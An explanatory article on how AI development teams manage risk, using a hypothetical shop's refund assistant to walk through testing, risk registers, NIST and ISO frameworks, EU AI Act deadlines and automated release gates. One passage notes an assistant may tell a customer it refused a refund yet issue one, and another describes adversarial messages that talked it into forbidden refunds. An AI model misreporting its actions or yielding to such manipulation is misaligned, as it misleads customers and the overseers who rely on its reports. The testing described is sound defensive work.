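# Risk management in AI development teams: continuous testing, recorded limits and visible assumptions

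## What a development team has to test, record and report

Risk management in AI development means finding out how an AI system could cause harm or loss, deciding how much of that risk an organisation will accept, and keeping the system within that limit as its developers change it. Both the laboratories that train the most capable models and the many ordinary organisations that build products on someone else's models do this work. In both settings, the development team runs the tests, sees the failures and chooses the measuring tools. The people who decide whether the risk is acceptable usually work in another department and know only what they are told.

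A six-person team at a hypothetical online shop builds an assistant to decide refund requests under $200. The assistant runs on a large language model (a program that learns to write by training on vast amounts of text) owned and operated by another company. It processes the customer's message, the order record and the shop's returns policy, then approves the refund, refuses it or passes the case to a member of staff. About 1,000 requests arrive each week. The team releases a new version every two weeks, so it has ten working days to build, test and write up each one.

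### Why testing an AI system is different

In ordinary software, a developer writes the rule. If the shop's old refund program rejected refunds for orders more than 30 days old, a tester could enter a 31-day-old order, see the refund rejected, and expect the same result every time until someone changed the code.

A language model can approve a customer's request in one run and refuse the same request in the next, because it generates a reply piece by piece and usually draws each piece at random from a weighted list of likely ones. Suppose an assistant built on such a model wrongly approves one kind of request in 5% of runs. A single test run has a 95% chance of missing the fault, and ten independent runs have about a 60% chance of all missing it (0.95^10). To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the team needs to run that case 59 times. For a test set (a fixed collection of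 cases on which the team measures each version) of 200 cases, that means 11,800 runs per release.

The assistant's behaviour also comes from data, so the team has no line of code to read when it wants to know why a customer with a broken kettle was refused. An appendix to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US standards agency, lists the resulting problems. The training data may not represent the setting in which people use the system, and there may be no correct answer to compare with. For example, two experienced clerks at the shop could disagree about whether a scratched lamp counts as "damaged". The team knew what to test for the 30-day rule, but NIST lists "determining what to test" among the difficulties with AI systems.

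Performance then drifts, getting worse even though nobody on the team has changed anything, because customers discover which phrases win refunds or the shop starts selling furniture. *Our Success with Artificial intelligence Hinges on How We Learn from Failures* is a catalogue of AI failures that MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, published in 2020 and updated in 2025. In it, a practitioner says that a released model's performance begins to decline on the day it goes into use, much as a new car loses value as soon as its owner drives it away.

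The last difference matters most to teams like the shop's. The supplier can replace the assistant's underlying model, and the team may learn of it from a change in the refund figures. NIST warns that a supplier may not disclose how it measured risk, and that its methods may not match those of the organisation using the model. MITRE describes the same problem in government purchasing, where the vendor keeps its training and validation private unless the contract requires disclosure. Some agencies gave the vendor all their data and forgot to hold any back as a test set, so they had no unseen data for checking what they had bought.

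Ordinary programs also have suppliers and go out of date, and MITRE accepts that many of the failures it describes apply to more than AI. AI differs in how long a test result stays valid. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), guidance for public bodies that build or buy AI, starts from the premise that there is no "final version" to validate against. It suggests reassessing the risks when the underlying model is updated, among other occasions. A team working on such a system needs continuous testing, which means repeating tests throughout development and after release, whenever the system or its surroundings change.

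### Risk, tolerance, register and posture

NIST defines risk as a combined measure of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. The UK government defines risk as an event that may happen and would affect an organisation's objectives, and scores its likelihood and impact separately. The difference seldom matters in practice, since under either definition a team has to ask how likely each event is and how large its effects would be.

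Risk tolerance is how much of a given risk an organisation has decided to accept. NIST deliberately sets no figure, leaving that to each organisation, its sector and the law. The UK government, which also uses the term "risk appetite" for the broader statement, wants departmental boards to sign it off and considers defining it the hardest part of the exercise. For the refund assistant, the tolerance might be that no more than 2% of decisions may contradict the returns policy.

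A risk register is the list of identified risks, each with its score, its treatment (what the organisation is doing about it), an owner and a review date. On the UK government's scale, likelihood and impact each run from 1 to 5, and the score is their product. A likelihood of 3 means a chance of 20% to 50%, and an impact of 3 covers a financial loss of £50,000 to £200,000. Two entries for the shop, with invented scores and its own currency in place of pounds, might look like this:

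| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Treatment | Owner | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant approves refunds that the policy forbids | 3 | 3 | 9 | Staff re-check 50 approvals a week | Head of customer service | Next release |
| Supplier changes the model without notice | 4 | 2 | 8 | Team re-runs the test set every night | Lead engineer | End of month |

This scoring is crude because a catastrophe with a chance below 5% scores 1 × 5, the same as a near-certain but trivial harm at 5 × 1. Teams may add weights to correct for this. A more basic problem is that likelihood is hard to estimate. The UK government acknowledges that new AI projects lack the historical data on which such estimates normally rest, and recommends combining expert judgement, model analysis and experiment. For a system like the refund assistant, testing therefore supplies much of the evidence for the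 likelihood score. Without it, the 3 in the table is a guess that readers can't distinguish from a tested estimate.

An organisation's risk posture is its exposure to risk on a given date, compared with the risk it has said it will accept, together with the controls in place and the gaps still open. Suppose that on 1 June the shop's refund assistant has an error rate of 3% on the test set, against a tolerance of 2%. Staff are re-checking 50 approvals a week, and nobody has tested messages in Spanish. The shop's risk posture for the assistant that day is an error rate above its limit, one working control and one known gap. A supplier's update on 2 June could change this posture.

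The word "posture" comes from security practice, where it is used often but defined in different ways. NIST's glossary defines *security posture* as the security status of an organisation's networks, information and systems, based on the resources and capabilities it has to defend them and to react "as the situation changes". The Australian government's *security posture* entry defines it as the level of security risk to which a system is exposed. *Risk Posture*, a glossary page from the security vendor NetWitness, covers both defences and exposure and adds a comparison with risk appetite. A vendor's page is weak authority, but it reflects how people in the trade talk.

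The main AI frameworks give little help to a team whose manager asks for its "risk posture". NIST's AI framework contains neither "posture" nor "risk register". Its nearest idea is a comparison between a Current Profile and a Target Profile, which describe how an organisation manages AI risk now and how it wants to manage it. The UK government's toolkit is based on appetite, tolerance and scores. Because the team cannot look up "risk posture" in either document, the manager and the team should agree on what the report will contain before anyone writes it.

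### Who does what

Developers choose the model, then write and revise the instructions and surrounding code. Testers examine the result. US standards refer to all such checking as TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Validation means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. NIST would like the people who verify and validate a model to be separate from those who build it, and ideally from those who do the day-to-day testing as well. The UK government recommends independent testers to counter groupthink and the sunk cost fallacy, the habit of persisting with something because one has already invested in it.

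A risk manager is someone outside the development team who advises on or decides whether its risks are acceptable. Senior leaders set the risk tolerance and are accountable for the decision to release. Auditors later check whether people followed the required procedures and whether the records are accurate. NIST cautions that a model's supplier may not have the same risk tolerance as the organisation using the model.

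Few teams can fill all of these posts. At the shop, the six developers are also the testers. The risk manager works in the finance department and spends most of the week on payment fraud, the operations director sets the tolerance, and an auditor visits once a year. The UK government allows one person to hold several responsibilities, and NIST acknowledges that small and medium-sized organisations may face different challenges from large ones. But when a developer tests their own feature on the last afternoon before release, the only check on their optimism is what the risk manager can work out from the paperwork.

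### Three tasks that depend on one another

Besides building the assistant, the team therefore has to make time to test during development, write down what the assistant cannot do, and tell the risk manager which of its conclusions depend on the tools it used. MITRE's catalogue is relevant to all three tasks. It groups 20 kinds of failure, each with real cases, and offers 16 lessons, drawing on decades of research in aviation and the military, where mistakes are serious enough that people study them closely. Because the cases were selected, the catalogue cannot show how often any failure happens. Most of them also predate the current generation of language models, and MITRE counts simpler automation as AI.

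MITRE's *We're Not Done Yet*, the online version of one chapter, gives four reasons why testing AI is hard. Three are uncertain outcomes, drift and people using systems in ways nobody anticipated. The fourth is "Pressures to move quickly", the tension between releasing a product soon and taking time to understand its limitations. This is a management problem that better testing tools will not remove. Yet none of the 16 lessons is about protecting testing time. The closest tells organisations to set baseline criteria for performance and risk at the start of a project, monitor the system automatically, schedule regular human reviews and keep the original developers involved after release, but it does not say where the time for this should come from.

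The second task produces known limits, which are recorded conditions under which the system fails or has not been tested. Untested conditions are easy to overlook because no failure has prompted anyone to record them. In MITRE's account of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Boeing at first blamed the pilots, although the causes included a faulty sensor, faulty software and a pilot manual that did not mention the software. Pilots did not know the software existed and had only seconds to respond to it.

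MITRE illustrates its lesson for the third task, "Make Our Assumptions Explicit", with a flower classifier. Developers train a model on photographs of irises that grow in North America, and it works well there. Users in Europe, where irises look different, will get worse results, and they can't know this unless the developers tell them where the photographs came from, that all were taken in daytime, and that one of the three types of iris was scarce. MITRE recommends that developers record such choices in standard templates and talk repeatedly with users, lawyers and others who will ask different questions. A shorter version, MITRE's *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021), adds the warning that "Checklists aren't enough."

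The iris developers knew that they had photographed in daytime, but a tool-driven assumption is harder to write down. A team makes this kind of assumption when it takes something as true because a tool's settings, method or output implied it, without anyone having decided it. For example, a team might accept the default pass mark of its testing software. Templates work poorly for these assumptions because people can only fill in what they are aware of. MITRE comes nearest to addressing the problem when it asks analysts and decision makers to record how an algorithm's output affected their overall assessment.

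A failure in any one of these tasks damages the other two. Suppose the shop's team loses two days to a payment bug and cuts testing from three days to half a day. It runs only the quick cases, finds two failures where the previous version had nine, and updates its list of limits. The shorter list looks like progress to the risk manager in finance, so testing less has made the record look better. Poor records also weaken testing. If nobody wrote down in March that the assistant mishandles the return of one item from a bundle, the team will leave bundles out of the April test set. And if the team assumes without checking that last winter's requests resemble this summer's, extra testing time will go into the wrong cases and produce more confidence than it should.

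MITRE describes a case in which these faults occurred together outside a software company. In 2014, UK immigration rules required some foreigners to pass an English test, and the authorities used voice recognition to detect cheating, such as one person sitting the exam under several names. The government did not understand how high the software's error rate was, and the employees it relied on to check each flagged recording lacked the training to do it well. It cancelled thousands of visas and deported people in error. The human check would have counted as a control on paper, but officials needed to know both how often the software was wrong and whether the checkers could recognize its mistakes.

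Practitioners and regulators disagree about where to begin fixing this. Some want the whole organisation to adopt a common risk framework, such as NIST's, so that roles, tolerances and records do not depend on each team's habits. Others want to make the tests part of everyday engineering, running them with every change and releasing only versions that pass. A third group relies on independent challenge, meaning critical review by people outside the team who have the expertise and standing to get a system changed. Many organisations combine these approaches. The shop could reasonably keep a register, run its test set every night and ask someone who did not build the assistant to try to break it.

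## The case for an organisation-wide risk framework

Suppose the online shop has not yet set its 2% limit on wrong refund decisions, and its assistant gets 6 of 200 test cases wrong, an error rate of 3%. The lead engineer wants to release it because the clerks who used to decide refunds also made mistakes. The risk manager, who is used to card fraud rates below 1%, wants to hold it back. Both have read the result correctly, but they disagree because the shop has never decided how many wrong refunds it will accept, what it should compare the assistant with, or which of them makes the final decision.

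People who favour starting from a framework regard that argument as typical, and they don't expect more testing to settle it. In their view, an organisation must first decide who may accept a risk on its behalf, give each risk an owner, and agree on a scale for comparing harms as different as a wrong refund and a leaked home address. Until it does, nobody has to act on a failed test. Comparing the system with the clerks also requires a decision. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI framework, notes that a system replacing human work needs some human baseline, and that such baselines are hard to set because people and AI systems do the same task differently.

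A framework can also bring together knowledge that no single team has. The shop's marketing department may run its own assistant on the same supplier's model, so one update could break both assistants at once. NIST advises organisations to manage AI risk together with other serious risks, such as cybersecurity and privacy, partly because developers often don't know how others will use what they build.

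Finally, a risk framework can help teams work faster. The UK government warns that without clear and measurable levels of risk appetite, teams keep running into obstacles that eventually stifle innovation. A team that knows its risk limit can release a version that meets it without debating the limit again every fortnight.

### The four functions of NIST's framework

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and culture across the organisation. Map establishes what a system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers what the organisation does about the results. Together they contain 72 subcategories, each a short description of something the organisation should have in place. NIST expects most users to set up Govern first, start on a system with Map, and return to every function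 as the system changes. The subcategories that matter most to a development team are these:

| Subcategory | What the organisation should have | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.3 | Procedures that match the amount of risk management to its risk tolerance | The refund assistant gets more scrutiny than the tool that drafts product descriptions |
| Govern 2.3 | Executives who take responsibility for decisions about AI risk | The operations director answers for releases |
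| Map 1.5 | Documented risk tolerances | At most 2% of decisions may contradict the returns policy |
| Map 2.2 | A record of the system's knowledge limits and of how people will use and oversee its output | Nobody has tested messages in Spanish |
| Map 2.3 | A record of how the team designed its tests and chose its data | The 200 test cases come from last winter's requests |
| Measure 2.1 | A record of test sets, metrics and testing tools | The team notes which version of the test set it ran, and with what software |
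| Measure 2.6 | Evidence that the remaining risk is within tolerance and that the system fails safely | The assistant passes messages it cannot interpret to staff |
| Measure 2.13 | An evaluation of the tests themselves | The team compares test results with the errors that staff find |
| Manage 1.1 | A decision on whether the system achieves its purpose and whether work on it should proceed | Release, delay or withdraw |

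Map 1.5, Measure 2.6 and Manage 1.1 together amount to a release rule. The organisation writes down how much risk it will accept, the team shows that the remaining risk is below that level, and someone decides whether to go ahead. Govern 2.3 makes an executive responsible for that decision. Under Measure 1.1, the team should document any risks it will not or cannot measure. At the shop, these would include the risks from messages in Spanish.

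NIST also publishes a Playbook of suggested actions, whose *Manage* chapter advises organisations to allocate money and staff according to their risk tolerance, so that the systems on which they will accept the least risk get the most oversight. It also suggests considering alternatives without AI. For the shop, that could mean keeping the old 30-day rule and hiring another clerk.

Version 1.0 of the framework dates from January 2023, and NIST said on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page in June 2026 that it was revising that version. The White House had told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Govern 3, which calls for diverse teams in AI risk management, is therefore an obvious candidate for rewriting, but the subcategories in the table have little to do with those subjects. NIST will update the Playbook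 after the framework. A team that adopts version 1.0 now should record the version number so that later readers know which text it followed.

### International standards and European law

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish two standards that cover many of the same topics. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, audits and reviews a company uses to run its AI work. Outside bodies can certify that a company meets these requirements. ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, offers guidance on AI risk but no certification. It adapts ISO 31000, the general risk standard from which NIST took its definition of risk management.

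For a company selling to cautious customers, the main practical difference is that it can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001 but not under NIST's framework. The certificate shows that a company manages its AI work in an orderly way, but that company could still produce a badly tested refund assistant.

These documents apply to AI of every kind, so they contain little guidance specific to laboratories that train the largest models. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a supplement for them, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI and Foundation Models*, and updated it in 2025. It keeps NIST's numbering and sets out priorities for these developers, including red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and thresholds for unacceptable risk. The shop can't retrain its supplier's model, but it could use the profile as a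 list of questions to ask the supplier.

In the European Union, some of this practice is becoming a legal duty. The AI Act's heaviest requirements apply to providers of high-risk systems, broadly the companies that develop such a system and sell it or put it into use under their own name. Under Article 9, in the text adopted in 2024, a provider must manage risk continuously throughout the system's life. It must identify the known and foreseeable risks, estimate them for both proper use and foreseeable misuse, add what it learns after release, and take measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system at suitable points during development, and always before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. Setting the thresholds in advance would have prevented the quarrel between the engineer and the risk manager, who each chose a standard after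 seeing the result.

Article 17 requires a written quality management system. The provider must set out which tests it will run before, during and after development, how often it will run them, and which managers and staff are accountable. Smaller providers may do this on a smaller scale.

None of these duties applies yet. An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an update from the law firm White & Case. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems had been due to apply on 2 August 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products, according to the leasing industry federation Leaseurope. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone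 uses. A refund assistant doesn't obviously belong on that list, but if the same six developers built a tool to rank job applicants, that tool would.

Opinions differ on what the delay achieved. The Slovenian regulator AKOS stresses in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the Act keeps its risk-based approach and that the main changes concern deadlines, supervisors' powers and legal clarity. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) sees that continuity as a missed opportunity. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real". Either way, a company planning to launch a recruitment tool in early 2028 has less time than the dates suggest, because Article 9 also covers testing during development, much of which will happen in 2027.

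### Scoring one refund risk

The shop's first risk register listed forbidden refunds as a 3 for likelihood and a 3 for impact, both guesses. On 5 October 2026 the team scores the risk again with the toolkit that the UK government published on 8 September, using dollars instead of pounds. The assistant's error rate is 3%, as it was in June.

The team starts by wording the risk. "The assistant approves a forbidden refund" would score 5 for likelihood however well the assistant worked, because at least one forbidden refund next week is almost certain. The description therefore needs an amount and a period. NIST's *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (2023), a guide to combining technology risks across an organisation, recommends describing each risk as a cause and its effect, and estimating every likelihood over the same length of time. The team writes: "If the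 assistant accepts claims that the returns policy excludes, forbidden refunds will cost the shop more than $50,000 in 12 months."

Of the six wrong test decisions, four approved a forbidden refund and two refused a legitimate one. Four in 200 is 2%, or 20 forbidden refunds in a week of 1,000 requests. At an average of $60 each, they cost $1,200 a week and $62,400 a year. Staff re-check 50 of the 600 or so approvals each week, which should catch one forbidden refund in twelve and reduce the yearly loss to $57,200.

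With only four failures as evidence, the true rate could be well above or below 2%. The lead engineer and the head of customer service put the chance of losing more than $50,000 at between 50% and 80%, which is a 4 on the toolkit's scale. The impact score stays at 3. When a risk has several effects, the team can use the highest impact score under the toolkit, which here is the financial one because few customers complain about a refund they wanted. Although the assistant has not got worse, the risk score rises from 9 to 12.

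The operations director now has to decide whether a score of 12 is acceptable. The toolkit describes five levels of appetite in words, from "averse" to "eager", for each category of risk. For financial risk, the director chooses "cautious", which permits a small remaining loss only if the tool brings some benefit. The words do not translate into a score, so the director adds the shop's own rule that no financial risk may score above 8. The assistant exceeds both this limit and the earlier limit of 2% wrong decisions, which still applies.

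The toolkit offers four ways to treat a risk. The shop could avoid it by switching off automatic approvals, transfer part of it to the supplier or an insurer, or accept it, but only if the score were within tolerance. The team chooses the fourth, which is to limit the risk, by sending claims of damage above $100 to staff. Reviewing about 60 of these a week, at four minutes each and $25 an hour, will cost $5,200 a year. The team estimates that these claims include only 5 of the 20 weekly forbidden refunds but half of the money lost, because the sums are larger. The yearly loss should fall to $28,600 and the chance of it exceeding $50,000 to between 5% and 20%, giving a score of 2 × 3 = 6.

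This still leaves 25 wrong decisions in every 1,000, or 2.5%. When treatment cannot bring a risk within tolerance, NIST suggests returning to the leaders who set the tolerance, who may grant an exception, change the limit or tighten the requirements. The operations director grants an exception for two releases, until 2 November. The complete register entry looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
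| ID and priority | RA-01, high |
| Description | If the assistant accepts claims that the returns policy excludes, forbidden refunds will cost the shop more than $50,000 in 12 months |
| Category | Financial |
| Likelihood now | 4 (50% to 80%) |
| Impact now | 3 (estimated loss $57,200 a year) |
| Score now | 12, against a limit of 8 |
| Treatment | Limit: staff decide damage claims above $100 and go on re-checking 50 approvals a week |
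| Cost of new treatment | $5,200 a year |
| Expected score after treatment | 2 × 3 = 6 (estimated loss $28,600 a year) |
| Assumptions | Test cases resemble current requests; the average forbidden refund is $60; staff recognise every forbidden refund they check |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Status | New treatment starts 6 October; exception to the 2% limit ends 2 November |
| Next review | 19 October, or earlier if the supplier changes the model |

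Most of these fields come from NIST's template. NIST would keep the assumptions and review dates in a separate "risk detail record", but a team of six is more likely to read them if they are with the score.

The entry covers one risk. The risk posture statement covers the whole assistant, for readers who may look at nothing else:

> *Refund assistant: risk posture on 5 October 2026*
>
> The assistant is outside the shop's limits. It gets 3% of test decisions wrong, and the shop accepts 2%. Forbidden refunds will probably cost about $57,000 over the next year, a risk that scores 12 against a limit of 8. From tomorrow, staff will decide damage claims above $100. The team expects this to halve the loss, lower the score to 6 and reduce the error rate to 2.5%, which is still too high. The operations director has allowed that error rate until 2 November. If it is above 2% on that day, staff will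 take over all damage claims. Staff re-check 50 approvals a week and should catch about one forbidden refund in twelve. The team runs the test set every night to look for changes in the supplier's model. Nobody has tested messages in Spanish or returns of furniture. All the figures above depend on 200 test cases from last winter, so the loss will be larger if customers now make more false damage claims than they did then. A decision is needed by 19 October on whether staff should handle all messages in Spanish until the team has tested them.

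The statement opens with the breach and ends with a decision for a particular person. If it opened with the new treatment and the expected score of 6, the facts would be the same, but a busy director would come away thinking all was well.

### From the team's register to the company's

Directors of a large company cannot read a risk register for every system. NIST describes how risk managers can combine the registers in stages, from single systems to departments and then to the whole enterprise. At each stage they merge duplicates, put the scores on a common scale and look into cases where two departments treat the same risk differently. There may be a good reason for the difference, but somebody should know it. They also leave out risks too small to matter at the next level.

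The result at the top of the organisation is a risk profile. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) quotes the US government's definition of a profile as a prioritised list of the most significant risks, rather than a complete inventory. Witte's *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (2026), a draft revision of the enterprise guide, keeps registers as the input to that profile. The draft lists AI among its subjects as "super intelligence", the term set for AI in US federal agencies by an executive order of September 2026. The purpose, according to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), is to express technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other risks and divide resources between them. Comments on the draft close on 7 December 2026.

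The clearest example of the benefit is the other entry in the shop's first register, "Supplier changes the model without notice", which scored 8. Suppose the marketing assistant and the stock-ordering tool use the same model, and their registers contain the same entry with the same score. Each team may reasonably accept an 8. A risk manager who compares the registers can see something no team could have learned from its own tests, that three departments depend on one supplier. The risk manager can then ask for a contract that requires notice of changes.

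Risks lose detail as they are reported up the organisation, however. By the time the refund risk reaches the directors, it may be a score of 6 in a long list, with no mention of last winter's test cases. NIST suggests keeping source identifiers, which let a director trace the score back to the original entry, but the director has to think to look. The agency also warns that some organisations have put more effort into following procedures than into managing risk, and that thousands of risk scenarios can overwhelm a small staff. In the cybersecurity guide, NIST tells organisations that are just starting not to wait for a finished register before dealing with obvious problems.

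### What multiplying the scores hides

The toolkit's bands are wide. Likelihoods of 21% and 49% both score 3, and so do losses of $50,000 and $199,000. A risk at the bottom of both bands has an expected loss of $10,500 (0.21 × 50,000), while a risk at the top of both has an expected loss of about $97,500 (0.49 × 199,000). Both appear in the register as a 9, although the second expected loss is more than nine times the first.

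On this scale, a rare catastrophe can tie with a near-certain trivial harm or rank below a near-certain minor one. Suppose the assistant has a 4% chance of causing a $5 million loss by exposing customers' bank details, and a 90% chance of causing $20,000 in minor refund errors. The expected losses are $200,000 and $18,000, but the toolkit's scores are 1 × 5 = 5 for the data exposure and 5 × 2 = 10 for the refund errors. A team working down its list would therefore start with the refund errors.

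The order goes wrong because the scores are ordinal, which means they show that one level is higher than another but not by how much. The toolkit's impact bands begin at £10,000, £50,000, £200,000 and £1 million, so each step up multiplies the loss by four or five, but moving from a 4 to a 5 multiplies the score by only 1.25. Squaring the impact score would put the catastrophe ahead, by 25 to 20, but any such formula is a workaround. The top band also has no upper limit, so a loss of £1.1 million and a disaster that ends the organisation both score 5. A laboratory worried about mass casualties would have to extend the scale before using it.

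Another weakness is that the refund risk's score depends on the size of loss the team asks about. After treatment, the shop expects to lose about $28,600 a year. The team asked how likely it was to lose more than $50,000 and got 2 × 3 = 6, within the limit of 8. Had it asked about losing more than $10,000, the answer would have been "almost certain" and the score 5 × 2 = 10, outside the limit, even though the facts were the same. A team under pressure could choose the wording that passes, perhaps without realising it.

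In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact, can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. A matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when the likely harms are mild and the unlikely ones severe, which is roughly the pattern in many registers of AI risks.

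Scoring can be defended because quantitative analysis, as NIST points out, is only as good as the values and statistical models that go into it, and a new AI project has little history to draw on. A team that writes "4.2%" without data is guessing as much as a team that writes "1", but the decimal point makes the guess look better founded. Simple scales also suit harms with no obvious price, such as damage to public trust, and people outside the team can understand them. Replacing scoring would also take time and training. NIST considers scoring useful for a first assessment and encourages numerical methods where data exist.

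That defence works for a first sorting of risks, but it doesn't justify multiplying two scores to rank them or decide whether one is acceptable. The refund team had enough data for a rough estimate in dollars, which was more informative than the score of 12. NIST lists methods that would refine the estimate, such as Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of plausible values for the error rate and the average refund and calculates how often the yearly loss exceeds $50,000. For risks without such data, a team can at least write the probability and size of the loss beside the score, fix the wording of thresholds before scoring, and send every risk with an impact of 5 to a senior decision maker, whatever its total score.

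### Whether a general framework can direct a team

A developer with ten working days wants to know how many Spanish messages to test and what error rate should stop the release, but NIST's 72 subcategories contain no such numbers. NIST describes its framework as "non-sector specific, and use-case agnostic" in the accompanying roadmap, and it had to be general for the same text to serve hospitals and online shops. NIST also says that the suggested actions are not a checklist, are not necessarily in order, and that organisations may select from them. One team could test 20 Spanish messages and another 20,000, and both could reasonably say they had followed Measure 2.3, which calls for evidence of performance in conditions similar to actual use.

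Supporters can reply that the numbers should come from people who know the sector. NIST is doing this for critical infrastructure, and in April 2026 it published a concept note for a profile of specific practices for operators who use AI. This is a fair answer for a power company, which will have a profile to follow, but the shop has to write its own with a risk manager who can spare only a few hours a week.

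NIST accepts that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where nobody has worked out how to specify a risk tolerance. The shop can choose 2% and change it later without much harm, but a laboratory deciding how much risk of a catastrophe to accept has no comparable way of finding out that it chose badly. Most of the people exposed to that risk also have no part in the decision. NIST says that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage them, though somebody must still judge whether such risks are present.

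Evidence that adopting the framework improves results would help answer these doubts. NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) leaves measuring any improvement to future work and encourages organisations to evaluate their own experience. It lists nine benefits that NIST expects users to see, including better processes, clearer decisions about whether to proceed, a stronger culture and more capacity for testing. All nine concern how an organisation works, and none is a reduction in failures or harm. The shop could compare its losses from forbidden refunds before and after adopting the framework, but the comparison would be hard to interpret because the supplier will probably have changed the model in the meantime.

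NIST states that using its framework alone will not bring about the accountability, culture and incentives that risk management depends on. The shop's register ends the exception on 2 November, but the operations director has a reason to extend the exception if their bonus depends on how many refunds the assistant handles without staff.

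## The case for building tests into everyday engineering

Between 5 October and 2 November, the shop's developers will probably change the refund assistant at least a dozen times. They will reword its instructions, repair the code that looks up orders, and perhaps move to a newer model from the supplier. Any of these changes can affect how the assistant decides, but the risk register will still show a score of 12 until someone reviews it.

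Some engineers think a risk assessment written separately from the software goes out of date almost as soon as it is finished. They believe risk management works only when every change starts the tests automatically, a version that fails cannot reach customers, and the stored test results are the record.

The argument is most persuasive where someone has a motive to ignore a problem. The operations director could extend the exception to the 2% limit in an informal conversation. If the team instead writes the limit into its release software, as 2.5% wrong decisions until 2 November and 2% from that day, the stricter limit takes effect unless somebody edits the setting. The risk manager can see any such edit and who made it.

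Writing tests also forces a team to settle questions that its policy leaves open. The AI developer Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how to handle unusual cases. A test case needs an expected answer, so somebody at the shop would have to decide whether a scratched lamp counts as "damaged". Anthropic adds that teams with a test suite can move to a new model in days, while others need weeks. Anthropic sells models and gains when customers upgrade quickly, but the point holds for the shop, which doesn't choose when its model changes.

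### One change, from proposal to release

On Tuesday 13 October, a developer wants the assistant to stop asking for photographs when a customer describes damage in detail. The developer adds a sentence to the assistant's instructions and submits the change, which is not yet live for customers.

Submitting the change starts a set of 40 tests that takes about five minutes and covers everyday requests and the failures the team least wants to see again. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and expects an assistant to pass nearly all the tests of things it could already do. The software grades each case by checking the shop's payment records, because an assistant can tell a customer that it has refused a refund and then issue one. An automated judge, meaning an AI model that grades another system's outputs, can assess whether the explanation was clear,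 although such judges also make mistakes.

After the change passes, a slower set of tests runs overnight. It runs all 200 cases through the assistant five times each, because a single run can easily miss an intermittent fault.

The overnight set also includes 150 adversarial messages, written to talk the assistant into refunds that the policy forbids. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) accept that software can do much of this work, but they criticise companies for attacking only the model and overlooking how it interacts with users and other systems. The shop should therefore send these messages through the whole assistant, connected to copies of the order records and the payment code.

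By morning, the release software has blocked the change and stored this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Stop asking for photographs when a customer describes damage in detail |
| Versions | Instructions 58; order code 31; supplier's model as named by the supplier that night |
| Test set | Version 12: 200 cases, five runs each |
| Wrong decisions | 45 of 1,000 (4.5%), against a limit of 2.5% |
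| Adversarial messages | 7 of 150 obtained a forbidden refund; 2 did so with the previous version |
| Result | Blocked, 14 October, 02:40 |
| Override | Operations director only, with a written reason |

The developer reads the failures and finds that most of the new ones are long, detailed and false claims of damage. With a narrower instruction, 24 of 1,000 decisions are wrong on Thursday night, and the software accepts it. The new version first handles a small share of requests while the old one handles the rest, so the team can switch back quickly if something goes wrong.

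A week later, a staff member re-checking approvals notices that the assistant refunded a whole bundle when the customer had returned only one item. The team adds that request to the test set, along with a bundle return that deserves a full refund, because otherwise an assistant that refused every bundle refund would pass. The test set has to keep growing like this because, as models improve, old cases stop separating good versions from bad ones. Anthropic advises teams to find new cases by monitoring the system in use.

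Real pipelines often allow an outcome between release and rejection. Maiorano's *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a marketing assistant that must meet thresholds on five measures: task success, keeping track of a conversation, speed, safety, and citing evidence where an answer needs it. An engineer reviews any version that narrowly misses a threshold, and the pipeline rejects any version that falls below 70% of one. In 38 test runs over four weeks, the pipeline rejected two versions, both of which would have passed without the measure of cited evidence. This was one company's system, with thresholds based on its own earlier results, so the study explains how a gate works but can't show how many bad releases gates prevent in general.

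In *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), researchers tested the gate more directly by deliberately damaging the instructions of assistants that sort customer-service and IT tickets. Removing important safety rules cut the share of results that complied with policy by 97 percentage points for customer service and 93 for IT, and the gate blocked both versions. It also blocked a subtler fault that lowered compliance by only 2 points for IT. With 60 tickets in the test, 2 points is about one ticket, so a gate this strict will sometimes block a harmless change by chance.

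### From Google's scorecard to test schedules

An early version of this approach came from Google. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) lists 28 tests for machine-learning systems, seven each for data, models, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for automating it. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals, so excellent data checks cannot make up for missing monitoring. One test requires an automated system that can block a model before it reaches users.

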